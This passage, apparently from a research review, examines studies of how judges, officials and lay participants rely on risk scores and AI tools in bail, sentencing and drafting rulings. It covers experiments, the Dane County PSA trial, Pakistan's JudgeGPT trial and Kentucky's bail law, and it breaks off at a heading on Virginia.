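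In the follow-up experiment, one group saw each defendant's COMPAS score falsely lowered by three points and another saw it raised by three points, as far as the scale allowed. The participants then gave the defendants scores of their own. Although both groups rated the same 40 defendants, the average was 3.9 in the group that saw lowered scores and 6.0 in the group that saw raised ones.

The researchers call this anchoring, but ordinary trust in the scores would have produced the same effect. Participants believed the scores were real, and someone who thinks COMPAS is informative should adjust their estimate toward its score. To isolate anchoring, researchers need a number that people know is meaningless. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack did this in 2006 with legal professionals, who rolled loaded dice before sentencing a shoplifter. Those who rolled a high number gave an average of eight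 months, and those who rolled a low number gave five. An irrelevant number influenced them despite their legal training, so anchoring may well add to the influence of a relevant one.

### Judging before or after the advice

If anchoring matters, people who commit to an answer before they see the advice should be harder to mislead. In Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, the group that made its own predictions first scored best on both bail and loans. It also had the smallest racial gap. When the formula predicted a higher risk, its influence differed between black and white defendants by 0.07 in this group, compared with 0.38 among people who saw the formula's prediction straight away.

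The order does not fully explain this group's better scores. In the bail cases, the group's first predictions, made before it saw the formula's answer to the case, already averaged 0.772, compared with 0.750 for people who never saw the formula. About two-thirds of the group's advantage over people without advice was therefore present before it saw the advice on each case. The participants had apparently learned what a reasonable estimate looked like from the formula's answers to earlier cases.

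In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested whether it matters if people see an AI's advice before or after making their own judgement. They gave 150 people from Spain three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that all pointed to guilt or all pointed to innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the witnesses in two cases and was deliberately wrong in the third, where it contradicted them. Half of the participants saw the rating and confirmed or changed it before giving their own judgement. The other half gave their own judgement first, then saw the rating and confirmed or changed it.

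In the case with the wrong rating, 66% of the people who judged first gave the right answer, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the rating. The wrong rating clearly did harm, but this comparison is between people who had seen it and people who had not. When those who judged first then saw the rating and had to confirm or change it, only 43% gave the right answer. In the other group, 34% were right at the same step, and chance could explain the difference.

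Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 had the right answer before they saw the wrong rating and 32 had it afterwards. At least 17 of them therefore gave up a correct answer even though they had committed to it beforehand, which is over-reliance in the strict sense.

Only 25 of the 150 people accepted the wrong rating outright, and the researchers conclude that they found no excessive compliance. But the totals imply that another 67 chose "medium", the only other wrong answer. They compromised between the witnesses and the machine, although the witnesses were nearly unanimous. A count of outright acceptances misses these people, and in a bail hearing such a compromise could still turn release into money bail.

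Agudo and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 260 Spanish speakers, nine cases and a scale from 0 to 100. They removed the more ambiguous witness statements so that every case would be easy. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, people who had seen a wrong rating put the probability of guilt at 28 on average, compared with 18 for people who had not. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 71 and 80. Correct ratings made no significant difference, perhaps because people did not need them in such easy cases. Once both groups had seen the wrong ratings, about 30% of each group judged all three of those cases correctly.

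Asking people for a judgement before they see the software's advice therefore produces a useful record of what they thought without help, but it may not improve the final decision. To do that, the unaided judgement must still influence the decision after the advice arrives. Agudo and colleagues suggest having the person decide first, the software flag possible errors, and someone else settle disagreements. They did not test this arrangement, and it would need a second official in a system where many bail decisions take a few minutes.

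### Scores that change what people care about

A risk score could also change how much a person cares about risk. A judge might believe that Cole has a 30% chance of missing court both before and after seeing his score, but detain him only after seeing it, because the score made the judge think more about risk and less about the harm of jailing him. If an experiment records only decisions, researchers can't tell whether the score changed the judge's estimate of the risk or how much the judge cared about it.

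Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tried to separate the two effects with 2,140 lay participants in May 2020. Some decided whether to detain defendants, and others whether to approve government home improvement loans. The instructions explained that risk was only one consideration. Others included the defendant's loss of liberty if detained and the loans' purpose of helping people whom banks turn down.

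In both settings, some participants saw a formula's predictions and others did not. A quarter of the participants predicted risk, and the rest made decisions. Green and Chen kept these groups separate because asking people about risk would have drawn their attention to it, which was the effect they wanted to measure. They used the participants' average prediction for each case to estimate how much risk the people deciding it perceived.

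In the bail cases, the formula made decisions depend more heavily on risk. Green and Chen's fitted model implies that, for a defendant whom people judged to be a 30% risk, the chance of detention fell from about 28% to 22% with the formula. For a defendant judged to be a 60% risk, it rose from about 70% to 79%. The overall detention rate fell slightly, from 44.5% to 42.1%, but the gap between black and white defendants grew from 8.8 to 10.4 percentage points, because more of the black defendants were at risk levels where the formula raised the chance of detention or lowered it less.

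The loan cases produced a different pattern. The formula lowered participants' average prediction of default risk from 38.5% to 24.3%, but they rejected 23.1% of applications with the formula and 22.1% without it, a difference that chance could explain. In a simulation where the formula changed people's predictions but not their attitude to risk, rejections fell to about 15%. The participants had become more cautious, which cancelled the benefit of the better predictions.

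Participants who had seen the formula relied more on risk in their decisions than participants who had not, but they did not seem to notice. They expressed less support than the others for basing decisions on risk.

A weakness of the method is that nobody measured participants' own beliefs about risk. Without the formula, participants probably disagreed more about each defendant's risk, so the average estimate was a poorer guide to what any one of them believed. That alone would make their decisions look less sensitive to risk, and it could explain some of the change in the bail cases. The loan result is harder to explain this way, because rejections did not fall even though predicted risk fell sharply.

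If judges behaved the same way, a more accurate score could make a court stricter or more lenient without anyone choosing that policy. A test of accuracy would not detect the change, because accuracy measures only how well people predict.

### Judges and other professionals

Fewer experiments have studied professionals. In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) tested 340 judges with experience of criminal sentencing. They varied whether the judges received risk assessment information and whether the defendant was relatively poor or affluent. The information made judges less likely to imprison the affluent defendant and more likely to imprison the poor one. This held after the researchers accounted for each judge's sex, race, politics and jurisdiction.

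Judges who only followed the risk information would have treated both defendants the same way, so automation bias alone cannot explain the result. Selective adherence might explain it, if the judges found a warning about risk more believable for a poor defendant. Or perhaps judges ordinarily see poverty as a hardship that lessens blame, but thinking about risk made them see it as a reason to expect more crime. Green and Chen note that the experiment cannot show whether the judges changed their estimates of risk or the weight they gave it. They make the same point about a smaller experiment with 83 law students, in which a risk assessment lengthened the sentence of a high-risk defendant and shortened that of a low-risk one.

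Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025), in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals’ Trust in Algorithms*, questioned 1,019 people with experience in police or legal work. About 42% were lawyers or law students, 31% were paralegals and 29% had worked in law enforcement, with some overlap. Fewer than 3% had been judges. The data are from October and November 2022, before most lawyers had used a language model.

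Each of the three experiments gave all participants the same advice but varied its supposed source. This makes the experiments a good test of whether people rely too much on automated advice because they think machines are objective.

| Task | Supposed sources of the advice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predict whether a defendant will commit another felony | A survey of ordinary people, an experienced judge, an algorithm | 6% more weight for the algorithm than for the judge, and 12% more for the judge than for the survey |
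| Decide whether to issue a search warrant | An anonymous informant, an eyewitness, a face recognition program | Equal support after the program and the eyewitness, and about 5% less after the informant |
| Choose a prison sentence | A prosecutor, a probation officer, an experienced judge, an algorithm | Sentences equally close to the algorithm's and the judge's advice, and closer to the advice of the other two |

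Faith in machines explains little of how respondents used the advice. When predicting crime, they gave the algorithm slightly more weight than the judge, and they had a sensible reason. The algorithm's description mentioned a statistical analysis of thousands of past defendants, whereas the judge was one person with ten years' experience. In 79% of cases, respondents still gave the advice less than half the weight, whatever its source. In the sentencing task, the advice was two years for a cocaine offence with a guideline range of five to fifteen. Respondents may have found such leniency more convincing from a prosecutor, who would normally ask for a longer sentence.

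The warrant task is the closest to police work. Every version described the source as 75% sure of the suspect's identity and mentioned no other evidence against him. About 48% of respondents said they would be likely to issue the warrant. Respondents treated the face match much like an eyewitness identification, which is also unreliable. A detective who did the same in Cole's case would give the match from the burglary photograph about as much weight as an identification by an eyewitness.

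Kennedy and colleagues also asked respondents to explain their decisions, and the explanations often didn't match what the respondents had done. One respondent wrote that algorithms "aren't super reliable for human behaviors" after changing every prediction to match the algorithm's. Another wrote that algorithms are good but had given the algorithm's advice no weight. Several people who doubted the face recognition program still said they would probably issue the warrant. At the end of the survey, comments on the growing use of algorithms in bail and sentencing were more negative than positive.

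Not all of this is contradictory, because a person can dislike a trend and still use a particular piece of advice. But the results do mean that a court cannot find out how much its staff rely on a tool by asking whether they trust it. The experiments also do not show whether respondents relied on the tool too much, because Kennedy and colleagues compared sources of advice and did not score the answers against what the defendants went on to do.

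### What written cases leave out

Written cases remove most of the extra knowledge that can justify overriding a formula. In Green and Chen's bail experiments, participants saw the five facts that the formula used, plus the defendant's race and sex. They had no police report, no lawyer's argument and no explanation for a missed court date. Because they had almost none of the extra knowledge that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call U, their departures from the formula were largely noise, and they unsurprisingly did worse than the formula. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well a judge would do after learning that a defendant missed court because he was in hospital.

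Written cases also contain unusually few errors and contradictions. The profile never lists a closed case as open, and no witness changes a story. Agudo and colleagues' participants had every relevant fact on one screen, so they could catch the error by reading. A detective checking a face match has to find the suspect's employer and ask for the work records. Experiments with written cases may therefore underestimate how often people accept wrong advice when checking it takes effort.

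Participants decide quickly and are not accountable for their decisions. Half of those in Green and Chen's 2018 experiment finished the whole task, including the instructions, in 12 minutes or less, which leaves under half a minute for each defendant. Participants could lose at most a $2 bonus. No defendant went to jail, and no newspaper would report a mistake. Real stakes might make a judge check more carefully, or follow official advice for protection, as Albright argues that judges in Kentucky did. Written cases leave out both pressures, so these experiments could overstate or understate judges' automation bias.

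Some experiments also give participants far better feedback than judges get. After each answer, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues immediately told participants whether the defendant had reoffended, and Green and Chen did something similar. Judges see outcomes only for the people they release, which may teach them to distrust lenient advice. Experiments that reveal every outcome cannot reproduce this distrust.

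Researchers disagree about how much it matters that most participants are not judges. Green and Chen argue in their 2021 paper that judges share many of the public's biases, and that the behaviour they saw online resembles what other researchers found in court records. But they also cite evidence that experts use algorithmic forecasts less effectively than laypeople do, and that judges often resist risk scores because they dislike the idea of software replacing or monitoring them. Members of the public who are new to a formula don't have that reason to resist it.

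Officials may also defer to a tool more in their daily work than people do in experiments. In Catalonia, prison officials use a tool called RisCanvi to rate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. Agudo and colleagues cite figures showing that the officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, even though only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. People in the experiments rejected or adjusted advice much more often. High agreement does not prove over-reliance, however, and the officials may have good reasons for caution.

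All of these experiments tested a score, a label or a match, and the newest data are from 2022 and 2023. No judge in them edited and signed a ruling drafted by a language model. A participant can compare the word "high" with seven witness statements in a minute or two, but a judge checking a draft ruling has to notice missing arguments and cases that do not support the sentences citing them.

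## Randomised trials in working courts

Two trials randomised the help that working judges received in real cases. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge deciding bail saw the PSA's advice in about half of the cases. This trial can show whether the advice changed the number of wrong decisions, but only one judge took part. In Pakistan, researchers studied 1,559 trial judges and gave a chatbot to some of them but not the others. They did not directly measure whether the judges' rulings were right.

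### Bail advice in Dane County

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the Wisconsin trial worked. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a clerk numbered cases in order of arrival and court staff calculated the PSA for each one. They gave the judge a printout for even-numbered cases and withheld it for odd-numbered ones. Only the clerk knew the numbers of pending cases, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group.

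The printout rated the defendant's risk of missing court and risk of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6. It also flagged some defendants for a risk of violence, and listed the age and criminal record behind the scores. It recommended either a signature bond, which allows release on a written promise to return, or cash bail, which requires a deposit first. Neither decision determines whether the defendant goes home, because some people pay the cash bail, and some with a signature bond stay in jail because another authority, such as immigration, wants to hold them.

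In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. Lawyers sometimes added facts about the defendant's job, family or record. The judge may therefore have had good reasons to depart from the advice.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 cases from this trial. They used only each person's first case, to reduce the chance that advice in one case would influence the decision in another. Their 2024 preprint of the same title gives the full counts.

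| Judge's decision and PSA's recommendation | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Judge signature bond, PSA cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Judge cash bail, PSA signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| **Total cases** | **943** | **948** |
| **Agreement** | **69.9%** | **75.5%** |

Seeing the advice raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), which is unlikely to be due to chance. The judge still departed from the advice in 232 of the 948 cases, just under a quarter. Without the advice, the judge would have disagreed with about 30% of the recommendations, so seeing it removed roughly a fifth of those disagreements. Participants in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' online study adopted a program's answer at a similar rate, in 23% of the cases where they had disagreed with it.

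The PSA's recommendations made the judge stricter with some defendants and more lenient with others. Among defendants for whom the PSA recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it on 43% when not shown the recommendation and 52% when shown it. Among those for whom it recommended a signature bond, seeing the recommendation reduced the judge's use of cash bail from 15% to 11%. These changes cancelled out, and the judge issued 705 signature bonds both with and without the PSA. A researcher who compared only the overall rates of cash bail would have missed the PSA's effect.

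### Measuring a change in hidden errors

Greater agreement with the advice improves decisions only if the advice is right in cases where the judge would otherwise have been wrong. Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error. A bad release is a signature bond for someone whom police then arrest for a new crime. Needless bail is cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested for a new crime on a signature bond. Because of the selective labels problem, only bad releases can be seen directly in the records.

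Randomisation lets researchers measure the change in needless bail without knowing how much needless bail there is. For example, a court could randomly divide 200 defendants into two groups of 100 and show the judge advice for only one group.

| Invented results | Without advice | With advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new arrest | 15 | 10 | −5 |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 55 | 52 | −3 |
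| Cash bail | 30 | 38 | +8 |

With the advice, the judge made five fewer bad releases but imposed needless bail in an estimated three more cases. The estimate depends on how many people in each group would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. That number is unknown, but it should be about the same in both groups because people were assigned to them at random. If it is 70, then without advice 55 of those people received a signature bond and 15 received needless bail, while with advice 52 received a signature bond and 18 received needless bail. A different number would change both counts of needless bail by the same amount, so the increase would still be three.

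The total change in error depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Give a bad release a weight of 1 and needless bail a weight of w. The formula is then:

Change in error = (change in "signature bond, new arrest") − w × (change in "signature bond, no new arrest")

The formula has a minus sign because each additional person who goes home and stays out of trouble is one fewer case of needless bail. In the example, it gives −5 − w × (−3), or −5 + 3w. If both mistakes are equally bad, w is 1 and the advice reduces error by 2 per 100 defendants. If needless bail is twice as bad, w is 2 and the advice increases error by 1 per 100.

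The formula also requires that the advice affect defendants only through the judge's decision. This condition would fail if a judge told Cole that a computer had rated him high risk and this frightened him into behaving. The formula further requires that advice in one case not change the judge's decisions in other cases.

Imai and colleagues published an earlier version of the trial's outcome data, which is enough to try the formula on real cases.

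| Dane County results | Without the PSA (943 cases) | With the PSA (948 cases) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new arrest | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) | −1.1 points |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) | +0.7 points |

With equal weights, error fell by about 1.7 percentage points. This simple calculation has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the PSA could have reduced errors noticeably or increased them. Error rose by 0.8 points when the outcome was a missed court date and by 2.0 points when it was a violent crime, but chance could explain both increases. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for the defendants' characteristics and also found no statistically significant change in errors, either overall or for any race or sex they examined. They call their estimates relatively precise.

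Each defendant received only one decision, so researchers cannot count over-reliance errors in the trial. The judge may have corrected mistakes about as often as they accepted bad advice, as in the earlier example of 100 invented cases. The results are also consistent with a small benefit or a small harm.

The definition of error is also narrow. If Cole would be arrested again on a signature bond, the formula counts cash bail as the right decision for him, even though he might pay the cash, go home and commit the same crime. To account for this, researchers would need to estimate what each defendant would do under both decisions, which requires stronger assumptions.

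### The judge compared with the PSA alone

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked what would have happened if the court had followed every PSA recommendation. The PSA never decided a case alone, so some of these outcomes cannot be known. In 159 cases, the judge imposed cash bail although the PSA had recommended a signature bond, and no record shows how those defendants would have behaved on a signature bond. The researchers therefore calculated the best and worst results consistent with the data.

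Even this range showed that the PSA alone would have imposed more needless bail than the judge did. Whether it would have made more errors in total depends on how the two kinds of error are weighted. For new arrests, the judge did better if needless bail was considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a bad release. At lower weights, including equal ones, the data did not show which did better. The 2024 preprint reports that the PSA alone made more errors than the judge on missed court dates and violent crime, even with equal weights.

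The PSA's recommendations may have been harsh more because of where Dane County set its cutoffs than because the scores were inaccurate. A separate formula, which also reflected local policy, turned the scores into recommendations. With a higher cutoff for cash bail, the same scores would have produced more lenient recommendations.

The researchers then looked for cases in which the judge would benefit from seeing the PSA, and found them only among defendants with a violence flag and relatively high scores for the other two risks. Showing the PSA in those cases alone would have cut the error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing it.

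The researchers also asked Llama 3, an open language model, to choose between cash bail and release using the facts that the PSA uses. In every group, Llama 3 chose needless cash bail more often than the judge did. Much stronger models now exist, so this result is a poor guide to current AI. Llama 3 also did not have the police officer's account of the incident, which the judge could read.

These results cover about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them to illustrate their method, ahead of the final analysis. The remaining cases should make the estimates more precise, but they cannot show how other judges would respond. Angelova and colleagues found that about one judge in ten did at least as well as an algorithm when overriding it, and the Dane County judge may do so too.

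### How often the judge sees advice

Raji and Liu argue that the result also depends on the share of cases in which the judge saw the PSA. In one version of their model, judges follow scores more readily when they see them more often, so the Dane County judge might rely on the PSA more if the court provided it in every case.

For example, suppose a judge who disagrees with the PSA switches to its recommendation 40% of the time when half of the cases come with a score, and 60% of the time when all of them do. If the PSA recommends cash bail for 10 more defendants per 100 than the judge would choose alone, its advice would add 4 cash bail decisions per 100 cases in the trial but 6 under full adoption, so the trial would underestimate the effect by a third.

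A trial that shows judges advice in half of the cases could also overstate the advice's effect in daily use, because judges may become less attentive as high-risk warnings accumulate. Nobody has measured which tendency is stronger in bail judges.

The cases without a printout may not show the judge's unaided decisions. After reading hundreds of PSA reports, the judge could have learned which facts matter most in the formula and applied that knowledge to every case. Something similar happened in Green and Chen's experiment, where people who had seen a formula's earlier answers made better first predictions in later cases. In Dane County, such learning would make the two groups' decisions more alike and hide part of the PSA's influence.

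Imai and colleagues tested whether advice in some cases affected decisions in others and found no significant evidence that it did. Their test shuffled the order of the cases but didn't change the share in which the judge saw a score. Raji and Liu point out that such a test therefore cannot detect whether decisions depend on how often the judge sees scores.

The researchers simulated other trial designs by dividing the Dane County cases among several imaginary judges. Changing how often each judge saw the PSA altered the estimated effect by up to ten times for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. Because the imaginary judges behaved as the researchers' model assumed, the simulation shows only that the trial's design could matter a great deal. Testing whether it does would require a trial with many judges that varies how often each one sees advice.

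### A chatbot for Pakistan's trial judges

Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, report a trial that randomised judges instead of cases. Working with Pakistan's judiciary, they built JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. It searches 129,235 court rulings and statutes for the ten passages that best match the judge's question, and the model receives these before writing its answer. Footnotes open the passages, so a judge can find a cited source quickly but must still read it to learn whether it supports the answer.

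About half of the country's trial judges took part. The researchers assigned them to three groups.

| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in a judge's work |
| Generic training with access | 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general |
| Generic training only | 182 | No | Technology and law in general |

The groups were so unequal in size because many judges wanted the tool and the judicial academy asked for more places on the targeted course. That course had six 90-minute evening classes. Judges practised legal research, summarising and drafting, and learned to check the chatbot's answers against the original sources. The generic course covered AI's limits and biases but did not teach judges how to use JudgeGPT.

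### What training changed

Forty weeks after they received access, judges with targeted training had logged in nearly 60 times on average and sent more than 200 prompts, compared with about 20 logins and fewer than 50 prompts for judges with access and generic training. The targeted course set five assignments that required AI, which explains some of this gap but not why it kept widening after the course ended.

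Use of JudgeGPT fell considerably over time. In March 2025, 692 of the 1,326 people with accounts logged in at least once. In May 2026, 234 of 1,531 did. These totals include a few test accounts and court secretaries. The figures do not show whether judges stopped using AI or moved to other chatbots.

The survey does not show that targeted training made judges use AI more often than access with generic training did. The share of judges who reported using generative AI at least weekly was 55% among those with generic training only and 13 percentage points higher among those with targeted training. However, targeted classes began in March 2024, September 2024 and February 2025, while both generic groups began in February 2025. Compared with the group that had no access, the increase was 21 points for judges who took the targeted course in March 2024, but only 8 points for those who took it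 in February 2025 and 7 points for those who had access with generic training. Chance could explain both of these smaller increases.

In the chat logs, about 40% of the average judge's conversations with JudgeGPT included general questions about the law. The judge asked it to improve existing text in 17% and to write new text in 15%. In about 8%, the judge asked what the ruling should be. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over a business and asked "what should be the fate of case?"

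Targeted training led judges to use JudgeGPT more for improving and summarising text, and less for general legal questions, than generic training did. The course had warned that such questions were especially likely to produce invented answers. A judge who asks JudgeGPT to correct a paragraph's grammar already knows what the paragraph should say and can notice if its meaning changes, but would have to look up the deadline for an appeal to check JudgeGPT's answer. Training could therefore lead judges to accept fewer errors by steering them toward output they can check easily, even if they don't check any more carefully.

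Mehmood and colleagues also classified how judges used the chatbot. In roughly 55% of the average judge's conversations, the judge sought information. In 17%, the judge had already decided the substance and wanted the chatbot to produce or edit the text. In another 18%, the judge handed over a substantial part of the work, such as choosing the outcome or writing the reasoning from the bare facts. This last group carries the greatest risk of over-reliance, but a judge who asks for a decision may still reject the answer.

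### More resolved cases

Pakistan's official statistics count resolved cases by district, so the researchers could not compare the output of individual judges in the three groups. Instead, they compared districts by the share of judges they had assigned to the targeted course in March 2024. Their model predicts that a district would resolve 9,239 more cases a year if that share rose from zero to 100%. The median share was about 20%, which implies 1,848 more cases, or 6.3% of the 29,200 cases that the average district resolved.

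This is weaker evidence than a comparison of randomised judges. Judges volunteered for the trial, so a district's share depended partly on how many of its judges signed up. Enthusiastic judges may work in courts that were already becoming faster. Mehmood and colleagues found little difference in earlier trends between districts with high and low shares, and the result held when they left out any one region. But they had only one year of data after the training began, and it was an unusual year. Resolved cases rose by 50% nationally between 2023 and 2024, so other causes could easily be involved. The researchers also added this outcome after registering their original plan, because they could not get the court records earlier.

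The size of the effect is also a reason for caution. In a cost calculation, the researchers estimate it at 38.5 extra cases a month for each judge with JudgeGPT, or about nine a week. Judges with targeted training sent only about five prompts a week in their first 40 weeks. Something besides JudgeGPT probably contributed to the increase, although one good template might speed up many similar cases.

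The paper's summary statistics also list the share of judges with targeted training as averaging 1.68, with a maximum of 48, although a share cannot exceed 1. The paper does not explain these values. The table may show the wrong variable, but if the main analysis used the same values, the 6.3% estimate could be wrong.

### Appeals and the quality of rulings

Faster decisions could be worse, so Mehmood and colleagues looked at appeals to other judges within the same courts. Litigants filed about 19 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases. Districts where the share of judges on the targeted course was 20 percentage points higher had a lower appeal rate, by less than 1% of the average. This difference was not statistically significant after the strictest corrections. Higher courts take years to decide appeals, so the researchers cannot yet say how often those courts reversed the rulings.

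The researchers also compared rulings that judges wrote before and after the courses. Detection software attributed more of the later text to AI when the judge had JudgeGPT, which suggests that some judges used it to draft rulings. The rulings did not become significantly longer or harder to read, and a language model's ratings showed no significant change in gender or religious bias.

Another language model compared the quality of each judge's earlier and later rulings without being told which was which. It rated the later ruling better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training, against 42% for judges without access. The difference may be due to chance, because a test designed for such small samples found no significant effect. Two Pakistani lawyers who judged 90 of the pairs agreed with the model's ratings about 71% of the time and with each other 73% of the time, leaving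 out ties.

These quality measures cover only 259 judges, who supplied the rulings themselves as coursework. Judges who had just completed a course on better drafting may have chosen rulings that showed what they had learned. The model that graded the rulings may also give higher scores to text in the style of a similar model, which helped to write some of them.

### Why these measures cannot detect over-reliance

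Suppose a Pakistani judge asks JudgeGPT whether the law allows bail for an offence. The chatbot wrongly answers that it does not, and the judge refuses bail. If the defendant cannot afford an appeal, or his lawyer does not know the rule either, the mistake never enters the appeal statistics.

Even when litigants appeal some of these mistakes, the effect on the appeal rate may be small. If wrong AI answers change 10 of every 1,000 rulings by judges who use the tool, and one of those 10 leads to an additional appeal, a district where a fifth of the judges use the tool would have one more appeal per 5,000 rulings. Clearer writing could prevent as many appeals as the mistakes cause, leaving the overall rate unchanged. People also appeal correct rulings, so an appeal does not prove that a judge made a mistake.

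A ruling based on a false statement of law can still be clear and well organised. The lawyers who assessed quality saw only the two texts, and the grading criteria did not require them to check every citation. Another measure counted references to statutes and earlier cases, but an invented case would raise that count as much as a real one.

The chat logs do not fill this gap. Mehmood and colleagues classified the conversations from the judges' prompts alone, so their results show what judges asked for, but not which answers were wrong or what judges did with them. Researchers could check whether false statements in the chatbot's stored replies reappeared in the judges' later rulings. They could also give judges from all three groups the same invented case and a draft ruling with known mistakes, then count how many mistakes remained when each judge signed it.

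## Court records before and after risk scores

The Dane County trial covered one judge, while court records cover hundreds of judges over years of ordinary work. Courts rarely assign scores at random, however, so researchers look for a law or a points cutoff that changed the advice for some defendants but not others. Kentucky and Virginia both had such a change.

### Kentucky adds a recommendation

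A Kentucky law that took effect on 8 June 2011 recommended releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the formula for calculating risk scores stayed the same. A judge who wanted money bail anyway had to give the pretrial officer a reason, but "flight risk" was enough.

The legislature was asking for a big change. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32% of all cases. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching judges' existing practice would have covered only scores below 4, while the law's recommendation covered every score below 14.

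Albright used about 131,000 first bail decisions to compare the low- and moderate-risk group with the high-risk group before and after the law. The share released without money bail rose by about half in the low- and moderate-risk group, from 31% to about 46%, and hardly changed in the high-risk group.

Even so, judges kept setting money bail for roughly half of the defendants whom the law directed them to release without it. Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* quotes Ashley Spalding, research director of the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, saying that judges often disregarded the tool. The records support this, but they also show that judges can disregard a recommendation very often and still be strongly influenced by it.

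### Scores of 13 and 14

After June 2011, judges received a recommendation for defendants with 13 points but not for those with 14, although the formula rated the two groups almost equally risky. Comparing them directly would overstate the recommendation's effect, because judges also heard "moderate" for one group and "high" for the other, and the label alone might matter. The share of defendants with earlier felony convictions also rose at this boundary, from around 40% just below it to 60% just above.

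Both differences also existed before the law, so Albright estimated the gap in lenient decisions at the boundary in each period and subtracted the earlier gap from the later one.

| Gap in releases without money bail | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 13 points (moderate) and 14 (high) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | +6.2 |
| Between 5 points (low) and 6 (moderate) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | +2.0 |

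Only 16% of defendants with 14 points were getting release without money bail, so an extra 6.2 points is a rise of about 40%.

The table's second row corrects for a change in what officers had to tell judges. Before the law, officers did not have to mention the risk level on the call, and afterwards they did, so some judges began hearing the label and the recommendation at the same time. At the boundary between 5 and 6 points, the label changes but the recommendation doesn't, so the gap there reflects the label. If judges react to a label equally whenever they hear it, they heard it in about 80% (7.9/9.9) of cases before the law.

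That limits how much of the 6.2 points could come from newly heard labels. The earlier gap of 6.5 points at the upper boundary contains at least 80% of the label's full effect, so the full effect cannot exceed 6.5/0.8, or 8.1 points. The law brought the label into the remaining 20% of cases, which added at most 0.2 × 8.1, or 1.6 points. The recommendation itself therefore accounts for 4.6 to 6.2 points. This is the 30 to 40% rise Albright now reports. A March 2024 version of the paper put the rise at almost 50%, and McKay repeats that older figure.

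The range of 30 to 40% covers only the uncertainty about labels. Chance adds more uncertainty, because Albright had less than three months of records from before the law, with few defendants at the high end of the scale. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. The effect appears at every score from 0 to 13, and among people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. A judge learns nothing from hearing that such a person is "low risk", yet the share of them released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

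### Why the judges changed

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) presents a related theoretical model, in which a recommendation changes what decision-makers want as well as what they believe, and they respond to it too strongly.

Immigration detention provides a rough parallel. Hausman found that release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by half after the agency's software stopped recommending release. But the software's risk predictions changed at the same time, so Albright does not treat the drop as a clean test of the recommendation's effect.

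The Kentucky records fit at least two other explanations. Judges may have thought the law showed how lenient the state wanted its courts to be, and felt a duty to respect that. Or the law may have made release slightly easier, because judges had to give a reason only when they set money bail. Giving a reason such as "flight risk" takes a second, but officials who decide cases in a few minutes by telephone may well drift toward the option that needs no explanation.

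It is also unclear how much the algorithm contributed to the change. Judges might have changed their decisions just as much if the legislature had recommended release for everyone charged with a misdemeanour, without a formula. Kentucky is therefore strong evidence that judges respond to official advice, but much weaker evidence that they trust software.

### A gap between Black and white defendants

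Before the law took effect, Black and white defendants at low or moderate risk were released without money bail at similar rates, 30% and 31%. The March 2024 version of Albright's paper estimates that the recommendation raised the rate for white defendants by 17.5 percentage points, but for Black defendants by only 9.4. The difference also appears among people with identical scores. The April 2025 version does not analyse race.

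Black defendants were 9.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail. If judges had followed every lenient recommendation and set money bail for everyone else, there would still have been a 3.3-point gap, because Black defendants had higher scores on average.

Megan Stevenson, an economist and legal scholar who has studied the Kentucky reform, suggested to The Intercept (2020) that this pattern arose because judges took "moderate" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black defendants. That would be selective adherence, with the same judge interpreting the label differently depending on the defendant's race.

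Albright's later analysis suggests that most of the gap arose instead because judges in counties with a larger share of Black defendants responded less to the recommendation for defendants of every race. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, under 5% of defendants are Black, while in a handful the share is above 30%. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of Black defendants a judge saw, the judge's response was about 4 points weaker. Once Albright accounted for differences in how individual judges responded to the law, the racial difference shrank by three quarters, and chance could explain the rest.

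The judges could still be biased. A judge might respond weakly to the recommendation because so many of the county's defendants are Black. Albright suggests that the recommendation may have offered less political protection in racially mixed places. Judges in those counties may also differ in experience or face more contested elections. But training each judge to treat similar defendants alike would do little to narrow a gap that comes mainly from differences between counties.

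### Virginia's sentencing score

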